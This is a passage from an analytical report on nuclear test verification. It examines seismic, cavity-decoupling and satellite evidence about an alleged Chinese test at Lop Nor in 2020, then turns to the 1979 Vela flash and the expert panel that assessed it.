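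Dando and Yeaw therefore agree on the main feature of the record but not on how much it proves. Earlier trials of this discriminant support Dando's caution, since it worked best when averaged over several stations. So does the Iranian earthquake of 2024, which also had a fairly high ratio.

The event that Gibbons and colleagues studied allowed analyses that are not feasible with one weak record. It had a magnitude of 4.8, so its ground motion was about 110 times greater than that of the June 2020 event, and stations in central Asia and as far away as Alaska recorded it well. The team could calculate a moment tensor and compare the waveforms with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests. They resembled those of the earthquakes more closely.

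Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told *Science* that nothing published about the signal showed it had to have come from an explosion, a nuclear device or even the test site. He thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused it. Such an explosion would be legal, and China might have had several reasons to set one off. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, also raises the possibility of a powerful conventional blast at Lop Nor.

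CSIS searched several ordinary earthquake catalogues and found no event at the site that day. The only candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away at 18:38 local time. This must be the event that the CTBTO's bulletin lists at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the disputed signal.

### Kitov's search for hidden events

Ivan Kitov's study seems to be the only detailed seismological paper on that day. Kitov knew the date of the alleged test from the news, but not the time or which time zone the date referred to, so he used waveform cross-correlation to search three full days, 21 to 23 June.

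This technique relies on the fact that two events at nearly the same place produce nearly the same wiggles at a given station, because their waves pass through the same rock. An analyst cuts the record of a known event, the master, out of the archive and slides it along the new record one sample at a time. At each step a computer calculates

C = Σ xᵢmᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ mᵢ²)

where the xᵢ are the values in the new record and the mᵢ those in the template. C is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The size of the signal cancels out, so a tiny copy of the master can score as high as a large one as long as noise does not distort it. The standard detector only asks whether the ground has started to move more than before.

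In computer-generated noise, the method can find a copy of a signal when the copy's amplitude is a tenth of the noise's. Detection is harder in real noise, which contains waves from other earthquakes, some of which resemble the template. The new event must also be close to the master event, within several kilometres for stations at regional distance.

Kitov chose 76 masters from the more than 5,000 events in the Vienna bulletins for the wider region, favouring those that the most reliable stations had recorded. He set each station's detector to trigger about once a minute, which produces many false alarms. A second step removes most of them. For each detection, the computer subtracts the expected travel time to get when the event would have happened. If these times agree to within two seconds across different stations, and the stations have a good enough record of detecting events in that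 area, the computer lists a candidate event.

The search produced 30 candidates: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. The official bulletin listed only the earthquake at 10:38. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, and most came from places already known for seismic activity. Kitov takes the timing as a hint that most were blasts at open-pit mines and other industrial activity. No analyst had reviewed the list, so some candidates may not be real events.

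Kitov does not give the times of the 30 candidates, so his paper cannot be used to check whether one of them matches 09:18. None is likely to, for two reasons. He estimates that cross-correlation lowers the detection threshold about tenfold, or by one magnitude unit. The Vienna bulletins for this region begin to miss events at around magnitude 4.0, so the improved threshold would be around 3.0, still above 2.75. The method also needs several stations. In a later application to Kamchatka, *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (2026) sets minimum scores for events recorded at three, four and five stations. A signal found only at Makanchi would fail such a rule however closely it matched a template.

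His masters also date from 2003 or later, and China's last announced test was in 1996, so he had no known nuclear explosion to use as a template. In a 2020 report, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Livermore suggested that templates from past tests might let the IMS detect new explosions at the same site down to a few tons or less. Searching the minute Yeaw named with records of China's own tests would be a much more sensitive check than Kitov could make. His search found about ten small candidate events a day in the region, many of them during working hours, so a faint signal at 09:18 is not remarkable in itself.

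### How a cavity muffles an explosion

CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, dates the idea of hiding a nuclear explosion in a cavity to 1959. In an ordinary underground test, testers pack the bomb tightly into rock, and the shock wave crushes and cracks the rock around it. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside. The pressure on the wall is roughly proportional to the yield divided by the cavity's volume. If the pressure stays low enough for the wall to spring back without breaking, the explosion is fully decoupled and sends out far weaker seismic waves.

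Doubling the yield at the same pressure requires twice the cavity volume, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 m for an explosion of about 1 kt. By the same rule, 400 tons would need a radius of about 15 m and a volume of about 13,000 cubic metres, or about five Olympic swimming pools.

Two nuclear tests demonstrated the effect. In the Sterling experiment of 1966, the United States set off about 0.4 kt in a salt dome in Mississippi, inside a cavity left by a 5.3 kt explosion two years earlier. The cavity reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, the largest reduction on record. In 1976 the Soviet Union also tested in a salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, at Azgir in western Kazakhstan. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the test from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union.

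Neither test is a close model for Lop Nor. A secret tester can hardly use a much larger nuclear explosion to make the cavity first, and China's past tests at the site were in granite and other rock. Liang reports that the US National Academy of Sciences expected a reduction of only 20 to 40 times in such rock. According to Kitov, chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved reductions of only 5 to 10 times, and hot gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Salt seals much better. A 1993 Sandia report, quoted in StratPost's *U.S. Says China Tested Nuke Week After Galwan Clash*, treated decoupling as proven and the cost of digging a big enough cavity as the real obstacle.

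### From ten tons to hundreds

For an explosion in firm contact with rock, the magnitude formula used for Lop Nor gives a yield of about 5 tons at magnitude 2.75. NORSAR's range was 3 to 15 tonnes, and Dando had earlier spoken of perhaps tens of tons. Yeaw, also assuming full contact with hard rock, gave 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 tons for conventional explosive. These estimates are reasonably close given the data. With only one station, a local error can't be averaged out, and an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of 2.5.

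Decoupling adds a much larger uncertainty, because the true yield is the apparent yield multiplied by the cavity's unknown reduction factor. The table shows the results for apparent yields of 5, 10 and 20 tons.

| Assumed setting | Reduction | 5 tons becomes | 10 tons becomes | 20 tons becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm contact with rock | 1 | 5 tons | 10 tons | 20 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 25–50 tons | 50–100 tons | 100–200 tons |
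| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 100–200 tons | 200–400 tons | 400–800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 350 tons | 700 tons | 1,400 tons |

The same signal is thus compatible with any yield from 5 tons to 1.4 kt. Rombach's estimate of 200 to 400 tons comes from the row for hard rock, and Dando's upper figure of perhaps a kiloton is near the bottom of the table. Rombach then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the chemical blasts in permitted experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because he gets a large yield only by assuming that somebody muffled the explosion, and there would be little reason to muffle a legal one.

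His reading of the second jolt as a collapsing cavity also fits poorly with a 20- to 40-fold reduction, which requires the cavity wall to survive the blast more or less intact. A wall could fail seconds later for other reasons, but a cavity that collapsed at once probably did not muffle the blast very well.

Ford suggests that a tester could muffle an explosion further by putting the bomb in a steel vessel inside the cavity, and connects this with the containment chambers that American intelligence reported at Lop Nor. He cites no test of a vessel and cavity together. The Soviet vessels he describes held explosions of up to 50 kg of TNT, about a hundredth of the smallest estimate in the table. Chambers like these suggest experiments far too small to have caused the signal at Makanchi. They are a reason to ask whether China observes the zero-yield standard, but they provide little evidence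 about what happened on 22 June.

The US government is still studying how well decoupling works. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve the detection of decoupled explosions. It also released radioactive tracers, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), and plans to use the data to check its models and refine its detection software. Public recordings from such an experiment could help outsiders narrow the range in the table, at least for Nevada's rock.

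### Could any measurement refute the claim?

Once an accuser assumes decoupling, the strength of the signal can hardly count against the accusation, because a weak signal fits a muffled test and no signal at all would fit a smaller or better muffled one. The CTBTO's 500-tonne detection limit doesn't help China rebut the accusation either, since it applies to explosions that nobody has tried to hide.

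Seismic evidence can still count against the accusation. Even the largest reduction on record, in salt, would not bring a 10 kt test down to magnitude 2.75, which rules out a test of that size. A cavity weakens the waves but does not change where they come from. If better records placed the event 130 km from the test site, or 15 km underground, they would refute the claim about this signal no matter how well China can muffle explosions, though they could not rule out another test that left no signal.

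Paul Richards, who had worked on the Kara Sea event, told *Science* that finer data from more stations could settle the matter. China's own seismic network probably has such data. "Let's encourage China to point us toward relevant data," Richards said. China has shown little interest. Yeaw told the Geneva conference that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States accepts near its Nevada site.

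Rombach thinks the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation makes the American charge more credible, but it does so only slightly. China has long kept its seismic data and its test site closed, so it would probably have stayed silent whether or not it had tested.

### The appeal to secret intelligence

Ford finds the American claims highly credible despite the thin seismic evidence, because US officials are "clearly not relying just on seismic data". He argues that no seismometer could have told them that China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons, so they must have other sources, which they understandably keep secret. According to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small nuclear tests. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear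 programme at the Carnegie Endowment, also takes the accusation seriously and thinks secret analysis may support it.

Such intelligence could legitimately change the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of small explosions and 20% of small earthquakes show strong P waves at a single station. Seeing strong P waves then multiplies the odds of an explosion by four. A seismologist who started with odds of one to ten would end at four to ten and call the evidence inconclusive. An official who started with even odds because of secret intelligence would end at four to one and call it a probable explosion. Dando and Yeaw could therefore both be reasoning correctly from the same record.

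The case then depends on what is in the American files, especially on how analysts arrived at the date. If an intercepted message or an informant pointed to 22 June, and analysts then found a signal from the right direction, the match would be strong evidence. If they started from the signal and looked for suspicious activity around it, the seismic record would add no independent support. Other evidence could include photographs of a containment vessel or radioactive gas collected by an American aircraft. US officials have not revealed whether they have any such evidence, and Yeaw declined to answer when Brumfiel asked whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

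In the Kara Sea case, broadly correct intelligence about activity at a test site led CIA analysts to mistake an earthquake for a test. Knowledge that China is preparing tests could mislead analysts in the same way, and Ford's argument shows only that Washington has sources on the preparations. He is also not neutral, since he oversaw some of the earlier assessments and supports small American tests in response. The intelligence may still be correct, but outsiders cannot check it.

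Radioactive traces fade over the years, but if the treaty entered into force, inspectors could still look for a buried cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration had been "quietly holding talks with China" about its growing arsenal amid doubts about China's compliance with the test ban.

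## Satellite images of test sites

Outsiders can also check an accusation against commercial satellite images. A country preparing an underground test has to dig a tunnel or drill a shaft, bring in equipment and house workers, and much of this happens in the open. The sharpest civilian satellites can now distinguish objects about 30 cm across. In 1997, when the CIA was watching Novaya Zemlya, only governments had images this sharp.

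### How analysts read an image

An analyst starts by choosing images, ideally one from just before the suspected event, one from just after it, and a series of older ones that show what is normal for the site. She aligns them and marks whatever has appeared, grown, moved or vanished. Shadows and snow change too, so images from the same season and time of day are easier to compare.

Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the Pentagon's imagery agency who now works for the firm AllSource Analysis, used this method at China's test site, Lop Nor. In early 2021 he noticed a grader and a front-end loader in the desert. He traced a new road for more than a dozen miles, from an old area of vertical test shafts into the hills, and in July found a drilling rig almost 27 m tall. An image from August showed a stack of drill pipes and a pit of lubricating fluid. From these he estimated that the hole was meant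 to be more than 500 m deep. The New York Times published his findings in December 2023, and the Star-Advertiser reprinted them as *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear test*.

The best evidence of digging at a tunnel is the spoil pile, the heap of broken rock outside the entrance. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so digging the 13,000-cubic-metre cavity needed to muffle a 400-ton explosion would leave nearly 20,000 cubic metres to dump, enough to cover a football pitch almost 3 m deep. An analyst would probably notice a new heap that large, but could not tell from it whether the rock came from one large cavity or from 520 m of ordinary tunnel, 5 m wide and 5 m high.

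Smaller signs need more interpretation. A researcher at the University of Tokyo examined radar images of five tunnels at Lop Nor. The spoil piles at two tunnels had sharp edges, which suggested that workers were maintaining them, while those at two others were crumbling. At the fifth tunnel, the ground outside and the access road looked unusually dark, as paved surfaces do on radar, and paving implies heavy traffic. Two objects about 3 m across might have been supplies, since their number varied between images, and a faint line running from the entrance might have been a cable. The researcher hedged each of these interpretations but inferred a "high possibility" that China would conduct nuclear tests. That conclusion rests mainly on an argument that China needs smaller warheads, which images of tunnel entrances cannot support.

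Photographs from the ground can supplement satellite images. In *The Underground Nuclear Test Site at Novaya Zemlya*, Pellegrino and Lewis mapped the remaining tunnel entrances at Russia's site and added pictures that people had posted on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

An analyst can be almost certain that an image shows a drilling rig, fairly confident that the rig is drilling a deep hole, and much less sure of the hole's purpose. Babiarz's wording reflects these differences in confidence. By 2017, a fenced complex at Lop Nor had a bunker with earth banks and lightning protection, well suited to storing high explosives, but he called the complex only a possible site for preparing nuclear devices. After finding the deep shafts, he said that "the overall indications are that they're preparing to test."

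Others can buy the same images and check such judgements. For *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape*, The New York Times obtained its own images of other Chinese weapons sites that Babiarz had studied and asked outside experts to assess both the images and his reports.

### Measuring ground movement with radar

A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare the strength of the echoes: flat desert looks dark, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Rodgers and Comstock combined this technique with optical images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to trace three phases of construction at an underground site in Iran.

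Radar interferometry, or InSAR, measures much smaller changes. The satellite records the same ground on two passes from almost the same position. If the ground has moved a distance d towards the satellite in between, the pulse's round trip is 2d shorter, so the echo returns at a different point in its wave cycle. The change in phase is

Δφ = 4πd/λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. A full cycle therefore corresponds to a movement of half a wavelength. That is about 12 cm for the Japanese satellite ALOS-2 and 2.8 cm for Europe's Sentinel-1. Because analysts can measure a small fraction of a cycle, they can detect movements of a few millimetres, according to the Royal Astronomical Society. The comparison fails if the surface has changed so much that the two sets of echoes no longer match, a problem called decorrelation.

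North Korea's January 2016 test showed that satellite data can be hard to interpret. Wei (2017), in *Location and source characteristics*, found possible ground movement in ALOS-2 data, while the Sentinel-1 data were decorrelated. Nobody had measured ground movement from a nuclear test since 1992. Wei suggested that the test had either set off a landslide of up to 10 cm on the western slope of Mount Mantap or lifted the ground. The radar had viewed the mountain from only one direction, so it was difficult to tell sideways movement from vertical movement.

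The much larger test of 3 September 2017 left a clearer trace. *Constraints on the location, depth and yield* reports InSAR measurements of ground movement on the sides of the mountain of up to 0.5 m along the satellite's line of sight. The ground directly above the explosion was too disturbed for this method to work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, therefore tracked how far recognisable patches of ground had shifted between sharp radar images taken before and after the test. This method is less precise than interferometry, with an accuracy of roughly 5 to 10 cm, but it can measure larger movements. The team combined four viewing directions to calculate the movement in three dimensions, and found that parts of the mountain had moved sideways by up to 3.5 m and a zone at the top had sunk by about 0.5 m.

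Wang and colleagues also ruled out a landslide as the main cause, because the ground had moved almost horizontally rather than down along the slope. They then modelled a cavity expanding and collapsing inside the mountain, using its actual shape, and placed the source about 450 m below the summit. Based on this depth and the seismic records, their best estimate of the yield was 191 kt, with a range of 120 to 304 kt. The slope of the entrance tunnel suggested that the bomb had been 600 to 700 m down, so the depth remained uncertain even for a test this large.

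An explosion as small as the alleged Chinese test of 2020 would be hard to detect with InSAR. As a rough calculation, if ground movement is proportional to yield, a 10-ton explosion at a depth of 450 m would have moved the surface by about 0.2 mm. At a quarter of that depth the movement might reach 3 mm, about the smallest that InSAR can detect. A larger explosion in a cavity would leave less movement for its size, because the cavity wall springs back.

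### Construction at Lop Nor, Novaya Zemlya and Nevada

Analysts were studying tunnel entrances at Lop Nor long before the present dispute. In 2009 the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis wrote on his blog, Arms Control Wonk, that a satellite image in a 2002 seismology paper was the best evidence that China was conducting subcritical experiments.

Most of the recent findings about Lop Nor come from Babiarz. In a 2020 image, he saw trucks, bulldozers and heaps of excavated dirt around the entrance of a main tunnel. In July 2021 he found what looked like another new tunnel, though NPR's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (2021) reported that he thought its purpose was far from clear. In 2022 he found a second drilling site, deeper in the hills, where workers had carefully covered the rig's support equipment. By 2023 he had documented a new test area of about 26 square kilometres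 with deep boreholes, roads, power lines and an electrical substation. More than 30 buildings at the support base were new or heavily renovated, and there appeared to be a training site for drilling crews.

In September 2023 Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, compared images of the Chinese, Russian and American sites for CNN. Their summary, Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Test Sites Are Too Damn Busy* (2023), found that activity had increased substantially at all three:

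- At Lop Nor, excavation of a large tunnel had continued. According to CNN, the spoil pile at this fifth tunnel had grown between 2022 and 2023.
- At Novaya Zemlya, trucks and cranes were at work on at least two buildings in the main settlement, one of which would be the largest at the site. Obozrevatel (2023), summarising CNN's report, adds that ships had brought in containers and that crews were digging tunnels and clearing roads in winter.
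- In Nevada, the United States had just finished one of two round-the-clock mining projects to enlarge U1a, its underground laboratory for subcritical experiments.

Lewis and his colleagues thought that Russia and China might be preparing subcritical experiments or getting ready to respond to an American test. They did not conclude that anyone had tested. US intelligence officials likewise told The New York Times that the construction at Lop Nor was obvious but its purpose was unclear.

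By February 2026, satellite images showed more equipment areas and housing at Lop Nor, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Brumfiel. But some construction in the region is unrelated to nuclear weapons. The New York Times' account of Lop Nor's revival included the expansion of an air base with a 5 km runway. *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) covers what appears to be the same base. It describes a flight-test centre where large new hangars suggest that a particular type of aircraft may soon arrive.

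### The CSIS comparison of March and June 2020

None of this construction shows when an explosion took place. Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of CSIS looked for direct evidence of the test that the United States alleges took place on 22 June 2020. They found few commercial images of Lop Nor from the period and compared two from the American company Vantor, dated 26 March and 25 June. Both showed the northern tunnel area, where China reportedly conducted underground tests of less than 10 kt before it stopped testing. The area includes Tunnel 5, the subject of much of the later work.

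Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant activity or change between the two dates. They concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. China could have tested elsewhere at the site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving anything visible from above. They added that if the American claim was true, China must have made a great effort to hide the visible and seismic signs.

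Two images can easily fail to show a test. The second was taken three days after the alleged explosion, soon enough to show a collapsed surface or a damaged entrance, but a well-muffled explosion would cause neither. Any digging could have finished before 26 March, leaving the spoil pile looking the same in both images. Vehicles could have come and gone during the 91 days between the images. If they stayed for ten days, for example, an image from a randomly chosen day in that period would have an 11% chance of showing them, whereas clear weekly images would be certain to show them. Lop Nor is also a military zone about as large as the state of Virginia, and the two images cover only one part of it.

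Babiarz saw heavy digging in a 2020 image, which could help if it shows the same tunnel, but The New York Times did not give the image's month. If the digging began after June, it can't have been preparation for the alleged test. If it began before March, CSIS may have seen no change because the work had already finished or paused.

CSIS also misjudged the site's geology. Rodgers and Bermudez wrote that Lop Nor was suited to muffled explosions because it "is built into a salt lake", and they compared it with the salt dome the United States used for its Sterling experiment. Satellite images show the dry lake bed, but not what kind of rock the tunnels run through. Liang reported in March 2026 that China had tested in granite or other rock. A reader who relied on the salt-lake description could have assumed that the seismic signal would be reduced as much at Lop Nor as at Sterling, and so greatly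 overestimated the possible yield.

The study suggested that China might have taken the risk to improve its warheads or to learn how to detect other countries' muffled tests. The explosion could also have been an accident. In December 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada site. The images give no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

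### The same tunnels for permitted and forbidden work

Subcritical experiments and very small nuclear tests both use plutonium and high explosives, and both need a sealed underground chamber, instruments, power and a way to bring equipment in. So an image can show that a country has the capacity to test and is active at its test site, but not whether a self-sustaining chain reaction occurred or what the yield was. The United States conducts its subcritical experiments in tunnels where it once tested nuclear weapons. Lewis and his colleagues pointed out that construction at U1a would look as suspicious to Russian and Chinese analysts as work at their own sites does to Americans.

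Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes an even closer match, the American tunnel experiment of September 2026. The experiment was legal, but its preparations might have looked to a foreign analyst much like those for a forbidden test.

Deep vertical shafts are less ambiguous. Patrick Rowe, who once directed drilling at the Nevada site, told The New York Times that "we never did subcritical tests in vertical shafts" because drilling them was so expensive. The shafts are therefore good evidence that China wants to be able to carry out large tests, perhaps only if another country tests first. They provide little evidence about June 2020, because Babiarz first saw a rig more than a year later and a small muffled test would not need such a shaft.

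Even before a real test, the visible signs can be faint. 38 North's *The Challenge of Predicting Future North Korean Nuclear Tests* (2016) compared images from shortly before North Korea's tests of 2013 and 2016 and found fewer signs of preparation the second time. Ongoing excavation at another entrance also made it hard to tell test preparations from routine work. North Korea announces its tests and has one well-known test site, so analysts had much more to guide them than they would with a secret Chinese test.

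Activity at test sites can also cause false alarms, as it did at Novaya Zemlya before the Kara Sea earthquake of 1997. According to Lewis, the activity that had put US officials on alert included a helicopter at an airfield.

More satellite images would not remove this ambiguity, so several analysts recommend access on the ground. CSIS proposed reciprocal visits to Lop Nor, Novaya Zemlya and the Nevada site, and in 2023 the head of the US agency that oversees the weapons laboratories suggested that foreign observers could attend its subcritical experiments. CSIS also suggested that if the United States insisted on testing, the nuclear powers could agree to allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. Such an agreement would end disputes over tiny explosions because it would abandon the zero-yield standard.

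### Who controls the images

The main studies of Lop Nor depend on images from a few private companies. Babiarz and the Middlebury analysts used Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of satellites, and CSIS used Vantor, formerly called Maxar. American satellite operators need a federal licence, and the US government can order them to limit imaging for national security reasons. The government can also cut off others' access to images it pays for, as it temporarily did with Ukraine's access to Maxar images in March 2025.

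The restrictions of 2026 were much wider. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Planet first delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. It would release some images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Vantor said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own limits. KeepTrack, a website about satellites, stresses that the government's request was not an order.

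Such requests are hard to refuse because the US government is these companies' largest customer, as the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger argued in The New York Times in November. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Militarnyi's summary of his article, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Officials feared that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets, which is a serious reason to withhold recent pictures of troops. But earlier images had also shown more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. Planet began restoring access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but had only partly restored it by November.

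Although these restrictions applied to the Middle East, not to Lop Nor, they show a weakness in imagery as independent evidence. Private companies own the images, but in a dispute over a Chinese test, the accusing government would be their biggest customer. It could ask them to withhold images that contradicted its case, and outsiders might never learn that they existed.

Other suppliers offer some protection against American companies withholding images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places those companies had stopped showing. Images of Lop Nor from a Chinese company would need careful checking, since the accused government could press the company to alter or omit images. The Washington Post faced a similar problem during the war with 128 satellite images of American bases that Iranian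 state-affiliated media had published. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), the newspaper checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images.

Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 m across, which is too coarse to show a truck at a tunnel entrance but fine enough to show a new road or a large spoil pile. The satellites pass over most land about every five days, so they had around 18 chances to photograph Lop Nor between the two dates CSIS compared. Those images could help show whether anyone was removing large amounts of rock that spring.

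## An expert panel with secret evidence: the Vela flash of 1979

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite some 110,000 km above the South Atlantic recorded a double flash of light, the signature of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The satellite could locate the source only to within an area about 3,000 miles across, which included southern Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, both parties to the 1963 treaty that forbids such tests.

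Much of the evidence was secret, as it is in the dispute over China. In the Vela case, the White House let a panel of outside scientists see secret material and later released a version of their report. The panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many government scientists thought it was one, and researchers using declassified documents have since challenged the panel's reasoning.

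### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

A nuclear explosion in the air creates a fireball that brightens as it grows and then dims as its surface cools, producing a short pulse of light. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain that the shock wave around the fireball then becomes transparent, so light escapes from the hotter gas inside and the brightness rises again. This second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. Some natural events may match this signal's brightness and others its timing, but Wright and De Geer know of none that matches both.

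The timing also gives the yield, because a larger explosion takes longer to pass through these stages. In 1979 the dimmest point between the pulses came after about 5 milliseconds and the peak of the long pulse after about 53. These times correspond to a yield of 1 to 2 kt.

The satellite carried two light sensors, called bhangmeters, which began recording when light was bright enough and brightened fast enough. Vela satellites had recorded double flashes 41 times before, and other data had confirmed a nuclear explosion each time, according to *The Vela Incident* (2006) by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

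One of the two sensors was more sensitive, so their readings always differed, but for light from far away they should have differed consistently. For example, if one sensor reads 20 when the other reads 10, the second should read 10 again whenever the first returns to 20. On a graph of one sensor's readings against the other's, all the points should therefore fall along a narrow line.

The points fell on the line for the satellite's records of 12 earlier nuclear explosions and for the short pulse of September 1979. During the long pulse they left the line, because the more sensitive sensor registered more light than expected. The sensors were only about 30 cm apart, so they had almost the same view of anything on Earth, but they could have had quite different views of an object a few metres away. This suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite.

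### Two panels in two months

The CIA first consulted three outside experts: Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; Stephen Lukasik, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency; and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Files* (1979), a one-page summary dated 10 October, records that they found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere". They also noted that the two sensors' readings matched less closely than usual and that testing at night was odd. They asked for a search for radioactive debris, sound waves in the air and naval activity in the area.

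In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalls telling his hosts that it was too soon to judge. They replied that they had to tell the president something, so he said he would bet two to one on an explosion. On 18 October he repeated those odds in a letter to Agnew and Lukasik. He also proposed that a larger group of sceptical experts examine whether a combination of other phenomena could have produced the signal, and suggested four names. The intelligence agencies were more certain than Garwin, and by 22 October they had "high confidence" that a small nuclear explosion had taken place.

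Later that month Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists. Its chairman was Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, a former head of the same Pentagon research agency and a friend of Press. The members included Garwin and two of the people he had suggested, the physicists Wolfgang Panofsky and Luis Alvarez. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, think Garwin's letter may have given the White House the idea for the panel, though another document credits two diplomats.

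The panel's charter, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, limited it to the technical question of whether a nuclear explosion had occurred. The members were to investigate whether the signal had a natural cause, "possibly resulting from the coincidence of two or more natural phenomena", and to put limits on the probability of such a cause. They were also to look for a malfunction and review all secret and public data that might corroborate the signal. But the charter did not require them to estimate how often a real explosion would produce mismatched readings on an ageing satellite. They also needed that probability, because an unlikely natural cause can still be the best explanation if the alternative is even less likely.

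The panel first met on 1 and 2 November and had reached tentative conclusions by January. Over three meetings it heard from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Naval Research Laboratory and others. Its final report, dated 23 May 1980, said that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion", although the panel could not calculate the likelihood. Press (1980), in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, gave the director of the CIA three reasons for this finding:

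- The panel had found no persuasive evidence to corroborate an explosion.
- Vela satellites had recorded other, non-nuclear signals that shared some features of explosions.
- The sensors had disagreed in a way not seen in earlier explosions.

Press added that if the satellite had failed, it had "failed safe", by giving a false alarm instead of missing a test.

The non-nuclear signals were among about a hundred unexplained events that analysts called the Vela "zoo". The panel suggested that the 1979 signal might have come from a tiny meteoroid that struck the satellite and knocked off a cloud of particles. A few fast particles reflecting sunlight would have produced the short pulse, and a larger, slower mass of debris would have produced the long one. The panel considered this explanation plausible but did not insist on it.

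Government contractors had studied simpler versions of the idea. One group estimated that two separate meteoroids would pass the satellite close enough together only once in a billion years. Another found that a single particle could reproduce both readings only if it was about 1 mm across, had exactly the right facets and rotation, and drifted past at about 1 m per second. These results make the simple versions very unlikely, but they do not cover the panel's cloud of debris, which nobody had modelled, or causes nobody had thought of. The panel had some reason to take unknown causes seriously, since the zoo showed that they existed.

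### From four to one for to four to one against

One member told the journal *Science* in 1980 that the panel had begun by thinking the odds were four to one in favour of a nuclear explosion and had finished at four to one against. In other words, its estimate of the probability fell from 80% to 20%. Bayes's rule shows how strong the evidence in between had to be:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if nuclear / probability of the evidence if not nuclear).

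The odds went from 4 to 1/4, so the fraction in brackets must be 1/16. The members must therefore have thought that everything they learned, taken together, was 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one.

The failure to find radioactive debris could account for part of this. If a small explosion at sea had an even chance of leaving no debris for aircraft to find, the lack of debris would contribute a factor of two, and the sensors' disagreement would have to contribute the remaining factor of eight.

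The 12 earlier explosions can hardly support a factor that large. Even if 22% of explosions produced such mismatches, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 12. With that rate, and if every non-nuclear event near the satellite produced a mismatch, the factor would be about 4.5. It could be much larger if mismatches were rarer in explosions, but the 12 records could not establish that. The starting odds may also have already included some of this evidence, since the CIA's three experts had known about the mismatch.

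The zoo counted against an explosion because it showed that the satellites gave unexplained signals, but it also counted in favour of one because none of those signals had the full shape and timing of an explosion. A careful scientist could shift the odds by a factor of 16, though the shift depended much more on judgement than on measured frequencies. Garwin attributes his change of mind to the graph of the two sensors' readings, the zoo records and the accumulated evidence for and against.

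### Sound in the deep ocean

The most important opposing evidence came from the Naval Research Laboratory, whose director of research, Alan Berman, led a large investigation at Press's request. His team searched recordings from the navy's underwater microphones, or hydrophones. Sound travels slowest at a depth of roughly 1 km in most oceans, and waves that travel above or below this layer bend back towards it. Low-frequency sound can therefore cross an ocean with little loss.

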